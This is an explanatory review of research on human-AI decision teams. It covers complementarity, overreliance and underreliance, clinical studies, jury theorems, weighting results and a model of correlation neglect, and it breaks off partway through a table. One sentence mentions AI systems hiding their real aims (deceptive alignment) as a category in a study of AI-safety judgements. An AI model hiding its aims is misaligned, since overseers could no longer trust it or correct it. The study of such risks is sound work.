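# Designing human-AI teams: what decision science, psychology and industrial engineering contribute to safe joint performance

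## What a human-AI team is and how its performance is measured

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that both contribute to one decision or task. For example, a radiologist may read a scan and then look at a program's reading of it, or an operator may supervise software that runs a chemical plant. Some teams do better than either member would alone, while others do worse than their better member would alone. Such underperformance is common enough that decision science, psychology and industrial engineering have each produced a body of work on its causes.

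People disagree about whether to call a person and an AI a "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word promises a companion that designers may be unable to deliver, and he prefers terms like "supertool" that make clear the person is in control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, keeps the word because it draws attention to coordination. The report adds that calling them a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility. The word also need not imply anything about the AI's mind.

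A bigger difficulty is that the word "team" covers so much. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five distinct kinds of team. One study in this literature has a person and a face-recognition system decide who may enter a building; another has two people and an AI fly reconnaissance missions. Hughes and Habli reasonably doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another.

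### Who does what

In by far the most studied arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In some teams, the AI acts and a person supervises. Engineers call the person's job supervisory control, which means setting the goals, watching whether the process is running normally, and stepping in when it is not. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that it matters a good deal whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction. When the supervisor's attention lapses, the first kind of machine carries on, while the second stays idle. The common label "human in the loop" doesn't make clear who is in charge. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop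 or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that in many systems with that label the person has control and the AI only assists, yet evaluators still concentrate on the model and neglect the expert.

An organisation can also divide cases between the AI and people with a deferral rule, which sends each case to one or the other. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tried a similar approach in content moderation, where the aim was to let a model make many decisions by itself instead of advising on each one.

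Finally, the human and the AI can produce something together, such as a text or an image. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of this work, describes authority by who holds it, whether it shifts during the work, and at what level of detail it applies. For example, a novelist might keep control of the plot and leave the sentences to the model. Joint products are hard to score because they seldom have one right answer, and most of the measures below assume there is one.

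### Two baselines, two verdicts

Augmentation means that a human-AI pair performs better than the person alone. Complementarity, sometimes called synergy, means that the pair performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

The same data can show augmentation but not complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The team did 14 points better than people alone, which is augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so it was not complementary. When people classified photographs of birds instead, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either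 could do alone.

The fair baseline depends on the realistic alternative to the team. If law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone, the team should be compared with the person alone. If an organisation could let the AI do the job alone, only complementarity shows that involving a person is worth the cost. On average, pairs in published experiments do better than people alone (a standardised effect of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35), according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in that analysis come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature cannot be used to test for complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves, within its model, that complementarity is possible only if an AI, as it improves, becomes able to help a person before it becomes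 able to replace them.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Both are right on 60, only the person on 12, only the AI on 20, and neither on 8. The person scores 72 and the AI 80. They disagree on 32 cases, and someone who always picked the correct answer in those cases would score 92.

If the pair keeps its answer whenever the two agree, everything turns on those 32 disagreements.

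| Right calls in the 32 disagreements | Pair's score | Against the person (72) | Against the AI (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (always keep the person's answer) | 72 | level | worse |
| 16 (toss a coin) | 76 | better | worse |
| 20 (always follow the AI) | 80 | better | level |
| 24 | 84 | better | better |
| 32 (perfect choosing) | 92 | better | better |

The pair must choose correctly in more than 20 of the 32 disagreements (62.5%) to beat the AI, but in only 13 to beat the person. Tossing a coin would give 16 correct choices on average, so augmentation by itself is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

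*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyses data published in 2021 on people who received one-way AI advice with explanations. These people achieved only 21–38% of the gain that perfect choosing offered. The ceiling of 92 applies only to choosing between two finished answers. In conversation, a pair might work out one of the 8 cases that both would have missed. Riedl and Weidmann find some evidence of this with two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone, the more skilled collaborators beat the ceiling by about 7 percentage points. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5, so the size of the effect is very unclear.

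### Eight patterns of right and wrong

When a person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then makes a final decision, each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) names each sequence and links it to the bias that makes it more likely.

| Person first | AI | Final | What went wrong, if anything | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Associated bias |
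|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | a shared error survives | detrimental reliance | automation complacency |
| wrong | wrong | right | nothing: the person recovers despite bad advice | beneficial under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance: the person refuses a correction | detrimental self-reliance | self-anchoring |
| wrong | right | right | nothing: the person accepts a correction | beneficial over-reliance | algorithm appreciation |
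| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance: the person gives up a right answer | detrimental over-reliance | automation bias |
| right | wrong | right | nothing: the person resists bad advice | beneficial self-reliance | algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | wrong | the person abandons a shared right answer | detrimental under-reliance | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | right | nothing | beneficial reliance | confirmation bias in later cases |

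Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The official names can be confusing (accepting a good correction counts as a kind of "over-reliance"), and other researchers use different ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten count every wrong decision that follows wrong advice as overreliance, including the table's top row. Another ten exclude the four patterns in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why: when the person's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Two studies with identical data could therefore report different rates of overreliance.

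In one of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse, radiologists judged knee MRI scans, saw a simulated AI's answer, and decided again. Over 1,548 decisions, the radiologists' first answers were right 76% of the time, the AI's answers 80%, and the radiologists' final answers 77%. The radiologist's first answer differed from the AI's in 507 decisions. When the AI was right and the radiologist wrong, the radiologist switched in 46 of 284 cases, or 16% (relative AI reliance). When the radiologist was right and the AI wrong, the radiologist kept the first answer in 202 of 223 cases, or 91% (relative self-reliance). Nearly all the lost accuracy came from underreliance, in which radiologists kept a wrong answer although the AI's was right.

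In the MRI study, the radiologists overrode the AI in 440 of the 507 disagreements, almost as readily when it was right as when it was wrong. They were willing to intervene but could not reliably tell when they should. These counts fit badly with Campagner and colleagues' interpretation of this study and three others as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

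### Three disciplines

Decision scientists ask how good a decision could be, given the information the person and the AI have between them. They write the task down as a formal problem with possible states of the world, information and payoffs, then measure the team's expected payoff against that of a perfectly rational decision-maker. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this approach to criticise case-by-case counts of over- and underreliance, which give a mistake on a near coin toss the same weight as an obvious blunder. They split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. In the hundred-case example, suppose the person follows the AI in 20 of the 32 disagreements, exactly as often as a perfect chooser would. If the AI is right in only 13 of those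 20, the pair gets 18 of the 32 disagreements right and scores 78 overall, below the AI alone. Telling this person to trust the AI more or less would not address the problem, which is that they follow it on the wrong cases.

Psychologists study why people take or refuse advice, and what changes their behaviour. In their usual experiment, a participant makes a decision, sees the advice and can then revise the decision. Some version of this design appears in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis. Researchers measure rates of switching, overreliance and underreliance, and often add questionnaires on trust. The questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, since a person can report great trust in a system that merely agrees with them. The evidence is also narrow, because 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices and 7 simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

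Industrial engineers test the joint system, meaning the person, the machine and their working arrangement as one unit. They decide which parts of a task go to whom (function allocation), run the arrangement in simulators or in operation, and look at how it fails. They judge it by its reliability, which means whether the whole system catches what one part misses. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the basic calculation. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6%. This result depends on the misses being independent. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair still misses 20% and the AI has added nothing. The calculation also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges both points, and regards correlated errors, such as those of a person who defers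 uncritically to the AI, as the most dangerous case.

### Why average accuracy is not enough for safety

An accuracy score gives every error the same weight. In a laboratory, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while a missed build-up of static electricity can cause an explosion, so a human-AI pair that makes more errors in total may be safer. Averages can also hide whom the errors affect. A pair may perform better than either member alone across all patients but worse than one of them for a particular subgroup.

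Final accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a team recovers from errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments by one person and several AI agents, with a log of who introduced and who caught each error. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48%. In 8–18% of all corrections, the person caught an error made by an agent, and the person carried out a repair only once. The lead agent noticed one of the person's own mistakes, a value wrong by a factor of ten. Designers can use such a log to decide which check to strengthen.

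A NATO working group, cited in the National Academies report, listed what a person needs for meaningful control of an AI system: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A supervisor with a stop button but only two seconds' warning lacks the time to intervene. This problem may never become apparent in routine operation, so the National Academies committee wants models that predict performance in failure conditions as well as normal ones.

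### Complementarity as evidence

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity, where a human-AI team outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, is evidence that the team's way of working is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI cannot check it, and nobody can compute complementarity for that one case, because the truth is not yet known. But the patient can reasonably ask whether this way of working usually gets such diagnoses right. A record of complementarity is evidence that it does, and so are sound validation of the task, training, monitoring and clear accountability.

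On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A team can't outperform a perfect AI, but a person who defers to one still takes part in a reliable process. If a human and an AI are both very poor judges, they can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone, yet still be unreliable.

Achieving complementarity also takes time and other resources. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of a well-validated tool. She and the tool nearly always agree, and each further round of checking takes scarce time and needs documentation that will survive cross-examination. Her laboratory may reasonably decide not to pursue the last small gain in accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues propose calling complementarity efficient only when the improvement, relative to the resources it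 takes, exceeds a threshold that the institution sets and defends. For example, a human-AI pair that gets 84 of 100 cases right, where the AI alone gets 80, avoids four errors. If the person spends three minutes on each case, each avoided error takes 75 minutes of work, which may or may not be worthwhile depending on the consequences of an error.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on past performance. A track record belongs to a particular model, used in a particular way by people with particular habits, and Ferrario and colleagues accept that updates and learning can undermine it. If a clinic's supplier replaces the model twice a year, the clinic will always be judging the current version partly by how earlier versions performed.

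## Mathematical results on when a pair can beat its better member

A pair can beat its better member by choosing between two answers only if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases and something indicates which of them to trust on a given case. The psychologist Paul Meehl described an example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer has a fact that the formula lacks and can see that it settles the matter. Most disagreements between a person and an AI are much less clear, and mathematicians have worked out how much a pair can still gain from them.

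### How shared errors shrink the gain

Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 cases with two possible answers, and an AI is right on 80. The best score the pair could reach by choosing between their answers depends on how many cases both get wrong. If their errors are independent, the AI also gets 20% of the person's 30 errors wrong, which is 6 cases. The table uses the correlation coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two sets of errors are unrelated and rises as they overlap more.

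| Cases both get wrong | φ | Score with perfect choosing | Disagreements | Share of disagreements the pair must get right to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 100 | 50 | over 60% |
| 6 | 0 | 94 | 38 | over 63% |
| 12 | 0.33 | 88 | 26 | over 69% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 84 | 18 | over 78% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 80 | 10 | no gain possible |

As the human and the AI share more errors, the highest accuracy the pair can reach falls. Choosing between their answers also gets harder, because the AI is right in a growing share of the remaining disagreements.

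Real pairs could often beat their better member by a fair amount. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of three people with AI models on judgements about AI safety. The committees were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%, but always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78–79%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, whose ceiling as a pair was only 74.9%. A human committee was therefore potentially a better partner for a model than a second model was. People corrected many of the model's errors on deceptive alignment (AI systems that hide their real aims), while on bias and fairness the model was often right where people were wrong.

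*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a similar count for 89 management pitches, which two small fine-tuned models and a panel of 48 experts evaluated. Both sides were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The two sides' errors are almost uncorrelated (φ is about 0.03), and choosing the correct side whenever either was right would have raised the models' 63% accuracy to 78%. But to beat the models alone, someone would have had to choose correctly on more than 32 of the 45 pitches where exactly one side was right. The experts' low accuracy makes that hard to do, even with nearly independent errors.

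### What independence buys

The classic result on independent judgements is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that every member of a group is right with the same probability, that this probability is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its reliability approaches certainty. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 14 such advisers and a coin toss for ties, the figure is 93.8% (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

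Voting does not make a pair more accurate, though. Two independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of cases, and every disagreement is a tie. If a coin toss settles the ties, the pair is also right 70% of the time.

Independence still helps a pair identify which answers are less reliable. When the two advisers agree, they are right 84.5% of the time, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A team could therefore accept the answers they agree on and spend its time on the disagreements. An 8–6 vote in the panel of 14 deserves the same 84.5% confidence, because under these assumptions only the margin matters. Users may find that hard to believe. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula, at least two of the 14 advisers will dissent in about 95% of cases, even though the majority is nearly always right.

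The gain from majority voting shrinks quickly once the advisers influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each of the other voters copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If two of the three advisers at 70% copy the third half the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 78.4% to 72.1%, which removes three-quarters of its gain over a single adviser.

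Advisers who never communicate can still share errors, because they may rely on the same evidence. A misleading scan is likely to mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Considering only cases with the same evidence could restore independence, but then the theorem's other premise fails, because both readers are usually wrong on the misleading scans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem that allows for this. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way. A second reader of the same scan can't raise that limit, but a doctor who has also examined the patient might.

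When a pair chooses between two answers, the members' accuracies and φ determine how often both are wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Serguei Kaniovski showing that larger groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies. An organisation that adds several AI advisers to one human reviewer therefore can't predict the majority's accuracy from pairwise correlations alone.

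### Why a fixed weight fails

A person might give some weight to both their own answer and the algorithm's instead of choosing one. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when this can let the pair beat its better member. They divide cases into types and give the person and the algorithm an average loss (a measure of error) on each type. They assume that the pair's loss on each type lies between those two losses, which makes it a weighted average of them.

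It follows that the pair can beat both members only if the person is better on some types of case and the algorithm is better on others. If one member is at least as good on every type, giving the other any weight can't reduce the pair's loss, and raises it wherever the other is worse.

Even then, a pair that uses the same weight for every type of case cannot beat its better member. If the person's overall loss is H, the algorithm's is A, and the person always gets weight w, the pair's overall loss is wH + (1 − w)A, which lies between H and A. To do better, the pair has to give more weight to whichever member is better on each type of case.

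Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease in two equally common types of patient. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5.

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

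This pair beats the algorithm by 0.05. With a weight of one half on both types, the pair's loss would be 0.625. In a second version, the weights and each member's overall loss are the same, but the two members differ less. The doctor's losses are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. The pair's loss is then about 0.53, slightly higher than the algorithm's. So sensible weighting is not enough for a pair to beat its better member if the members' strengths are too similar.

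The general condition combines both requirements. When the algorithm is better overall, the pair beats it exactly when

(H − A) × (average weight on the person) < Cov(weight on the person, algorithm's excess loss − person's excess loss),

where "excess loss" means loss on this type of case minus that member's own average, and Cov is the covariance, which is large when the two quantities rise and fall together. The left side is the cost of listening to the weaker member at all. The right side is the benefit of listening at the right times. In the table, the cost is 0.125 and the benefit 0.175, which gives the gain of 0.05. In the second version the benefit is only 0.10.

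A pair can beat its better member even when both members find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both do worse on type 1 than on type 2, and the pair still gains 0.05 because the doctor is far better than the algorithm on type 2. They also prove that a pair that beats both members can't improve on the unaided person for every type of case. In the table, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Perfect weighting could at best have kept it at 0.35.

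The result that fixed weights fail assumes that the pair's loss lies between its members' losses, which often isn't true when the task is to estimate a number. For example, if the true value is 100 and the person estimates 90 and the AI 110, their average is exactly right. When both make unbiased errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, so the error is halved at ρ = 0 and unchanged at ρ = 1. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shows that averaging numerical estimates can even beat a stricter benchmark, the better member's answer on each individual case. Choosing one of the two answers can at best match that benchmark. Requiring a pair to beat it seems too strict for most purposes, since a pair that always chose the better answer would fail.

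### The no-free-lunch theorem

A pair can decide whom to trust by asking each member how confident they are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this does not guarantee the pair will beat its better member, even if each member's confidence exactly matches how often they are right.

Each agent, human or AI, gives a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answer is yes, so that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which it gives 80%. An agent working alone answers yes if its probability is above 50% and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a single yes or no, such as averaging them or following the most confident agent. A strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting with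 calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This is a very weak requirement, because it only rules out being less accurate than every agent.

By the theorem, every reliable strategy in effect always follows the same agent. Any strategy that switches between agents will, in some setting, do worse than every one of those agents. There are two exceptions. When the followed agent's probability is exactly 50%, the strategy may give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one. The other exception is certainty, discussed below.

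In a small example with 100 cases, the person and the AI are both calibrated, but following whichever is more confident does worse than following either one alone.

| Cases | Person's probability | AI's probability | True answer is yes | Person right | AI right | More confident agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
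| 40 | 80% | 90% | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 100 | | | 80 | 82 | 82 | 80 |

The person and the AI each score 82, but the pair scores 80 because of the 20 cases on which they disagree. In the first row, the AI is more confident only because it can't distinguish those 10 cases from the 40 in the row below, and 80% is the correct figure across all 50. The person has noticed something that sets the 10 apart and is rightly less sure. In the third row, their roles are reversed. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% on the disputed cases and also scores 80.

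Peng and colleagues' proof turns this kind of trap into a general recipe. If a strategy doesn't always follow the person, there must be some pair of probabilities at which it overrules the person. Say it answers yes when the person gives 40% and the AI 80%. Now construct a setting with 17 cases:

- In 3 cases the true answer is no, and the two agents give exactly these probabilities.
- In 2 cases the answer is yes, but the person can't tell them from the first 3. The person's 40% is therefore calibrated (2 out of 5). The AI recognises these cases and is certain.
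- In 12 cases the answer is yes, but the AI can't tell them from the first 3. The AI's 80% is therefore calibrated (12 out of 15). The person recognises these cases and is certain.

The strategy gets the first 3 cases wrong. The AI makes the same 3 errors, while the person makes only 2. So the strategy does no better than the AI and worse than the person. If the strategy also overrules the AI at some other pair of probabilities, the same method gives a setting in which it does worse than the AI and no better than the person. Mixing the two settings produces one in which the strategy does worse than both the person and the AI.

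The exception is an agent that is certain, meaning it assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated agent is always right when it is certain, so following it is safe even if the other agent disagrees. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the 5% of cases where the agent is wrong may be concentrated among those where the other agent disagrees. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one member make the decisions and the other step in only to fix obvious mistakes. In practice, people and AI systems are sometimes wrong when they feel or appear certain, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

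The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't show that gains are rare. Campagner and colleagues slightly overstate it when they take it to mean that a uniform rule based only on the agents' accuracies generally can't produce a gain. A rule that uses only the two probabilities can do very well in a particular setting. In the 100 cases above, answering no whenever the person and the AI disagree scores 84, better than either member. But knowing that this rule would work requires a record of both members' answers and the correct answers in cases where they disagree, which the probabilities alone don't provide.

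Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this result. One is such a record, which deferral methods depend on. The other is independence between the person and the AI, as in Condorcet's theorem, but they think nobody can generally ensure this. They leave some questions open, including what happens when there are more than two possible answers. The result depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the pair instead reports a probability scored by squared error, a simple average of the two members' probabilities is never worse than the worse member.

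### When the AI's quality is uncertain

People often know what an AI predicted but not which predictions were right. A scientist, for example, can easily collect an AI's forecasts for hundreds of possible experiments and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts are right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study when someone in her position can find a way of using the AI that is sure not to leave her worse off than working alone and sometimes leaves her better off.

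If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any information in them that she lacked would be useful. If she knows only that they have at least some minimum relation to the truth, the correlation of errors becomes crucial. When her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can always gain by adjusting her own forecast slightly in the direction of whatever in the AI's forecast her own doesn't predict. When they are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only if

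γ < δ × (the share of variance in her own forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. With δ at 0.5, a forecaster whose forecasts are 60% noise can tolerate a γ of up to 0.3, while one whose forecasts are 20% noise can tolerate only 0.1. The better she is, the harder it is for her to justify using an AI whose errors resemble her own.

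Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are now well behind the best models. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure may be so high partly because events that nobody could have foreseen push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

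They also tried prompts that might make the model's errors less like people's. Only one attempt produced a negative correlation, when asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments moved it from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The less accurate model was therefore a better partner, though the improvement was tiny.

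### When each side corrects the other

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions based on the pair's final decisions when its members disagree, without assuming anything about how the pair reaches them. Human correction holds if the person is right more often than not when the final decision sides with them against the AI. Algorithmic correction is the same condition with the roles reversed.

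If the pair always keeps an answer on which both members agree, it beats both of them exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. When the AI is more accurate, human correction is enough, because algorithmic correction then follows. Algorithmic correction is likewise enough when the person is more accurate, since it then implies human correction.

Real people sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share, so the full version of the result has an extra term:

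- The pair's lead over the AI, in cases, is the number of times the person rightly kept their own answer, minus the number of times they wrongly kept it, minus a penalty.
- Its lead over the person is the number of right switches to the AI's answer, minus the number of wrong switches, minus the same penalty.
- The penalty is the number of shared right answers that the person abandoned, minus the number of shared wrong answers that they put right.

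The pair beats both members if and only if both leads are positive, because this condition restates the definition of complementarity. It can't predict whether a new team will succeed, but it does show which kind of decision makes an existing team lose its advantage.

Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to the knee MRI study and six other clinical studies with the same design. The percentages below for keeping an answer come from their counts and cover only cases in which exactly one member of the pair was right at first.

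| Study | Clinician / AI / final accuracy | Clinician kept own right answer | Clinician kept own wrong answer | Final minus better member (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 / 80 / 77% | 91% | 84% | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 / 70 / 66% | 86% | 59% | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 / 83 / 78% | 85% | 63% | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 78 / 81 / 80% | 85% | 66% | −0.5 |
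| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 / 80 / 84% | 78% | 66% | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 / 73 / 80% | 64% | 23% | +3.4 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 / 78 / 88% | 90% | 19% | +9.4 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies. Human correction held only in the last three, which are also the three in which the pair beat both members. In the X-ray study, clinicians abandoned 16 right answers that they shared with the algorithm and corrected only 10 shared wrong ones, but they handled disagreements well enough that the pair still gained. In the colorectal study, clinicians corrected 245 shared wrong answers and abandoned 173 shared right ones, a net gain of 72 that they could not have achieved by only choosing between their own answer and the algorithm's.

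The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to the "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage suppresses human correction, but the MRI study fits that explanation poorly and the other failures fit it little better. Clinicians kept their own answer in 68–87% of disagreements in the four failures, compared with 47–73% in the successes. The studies also differ in specialty, difficulty and type of AI. Both studies with a real AI system succeeded, but only one of the five with a simulated AI did.

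A simpler explanation is that a better AI is harder for people to improve on, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In the ECG study, the AI alone was right in 173 disagreements and the clinician alone in 83. To beat the AI, clinicians had to keep their right answers in these disagreements at more than 2.1 times the rate at which they kept their wrong ones, ignoring the few cases where they changed an answer they shared with the AI. Their actual ratio was about 1.5. In the colitis study, clinicians were less discerning, with a ratio of about 1.2, but they started out more accurate than the AI and needed only 0.8.

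The requirement rises steeply as AI improves. If a person is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the AI is right more than six times as often as the person. For the pair to beat the AI, the person would have to be over six times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. The clinicians did not reach that ratio in any of the seven studies.

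## A model of how people weigh AI advice against their own evidence

Counts of right and wrong switches show where a pair loses accuracy, but not why people switch when they do. Six researchers at MIT and Northwestern University have proposed a model to explain this, in two versions published in February and November 2026. They start with the evidence the person and the AI each have, and work out what happens when the person combines it badly. The outcome depends a lot on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has.

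### What the AI adds

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss from the best possible decision. For someone who already has their own evidence, the value of an AI's advice is only how much further it can lower that loss. An excellent AI's advice may be worth almost nothing to an expert if both read the same X-ray and notice the same things.

AI advice can also be worth far more when combined with a person's own evidence than alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. Among a million people, the AI flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a person it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true for the doctor. But both flag 490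 of the same ill people and only about 100 of the same healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83% chance of being ill. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, they would treat no one based on either source alone, but would treat almost half of those who are ill by using both.

Real people don't always make the best possible decision. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, the February paper proves that

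gain from the AI's advice = the most the advice could add − the loss from combining it badly.

The advice does harm when the second term is larger. A perfectly rational person could never be worse off on average, because they could ignore the advice. The equation also assumes that people use their own evidence perfectly when they work alone, which overstates their unaided performance.

### Cues, overlap and trust

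Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the November paper, apply this idea to yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the outset. The model has five ingredients:

- Cues are small, noisy pieces of evidence about the answer. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or a telling feature of one of the options.
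- Capability, written τH for the person and τA for the AI, is the number of cues each has multiplied by how informative a cue is.
- Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.
- Awareness, written α, is how much of the overlap the person recognises. At α = 1 they see all of it, and at α = 0 they treat the AI's evidence as entirely new.
- Trust, written β, multiplies the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence. At β = 1 they take it at face value, and at β = 0.5 they halve it.

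Each side adds up its cues to get a score, which is the log-odds of "yes". Measured in the direction of the true answer, the score has mean τ and variance 2τ, where τ is that side's capability. Someone who relies on the score alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A capability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 1 gives 76.0% and 3 gives 89.0%.

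After seeing the AI's score, the person takes a weighted sum of the two and answers yes if it is positive. For each unit of weight on their own score, a rational person would give the AI's score a weight of

τH(1 − λ) / (τH − λτA).

A person with α = 0 and β = 1 adds the two scores and so counts the shared cues twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

A better AI's evidence doesn't necessarily overlap less with the person's own. If the AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the expected proportion of overlap stays the same, because each added cue is as likely as the earlier ones to be one the person already has.

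### When ignoring the overlap does harm

The sum of the two scores has mean τH + τA and variance 2(τH + τA + 2λτA), where the last term comes from double counting. The person who ignores overlap and fully trusts the AI is therefore right with probability

Φ( (τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA)) ).

The table sets τH to 1, so the person alone always scores 76.0%.

| Overlap λ | AI's capability τA | AI alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Pair, weighing rationally | Most accurate of person, AI and pair that ignores overlap |
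|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% | person |
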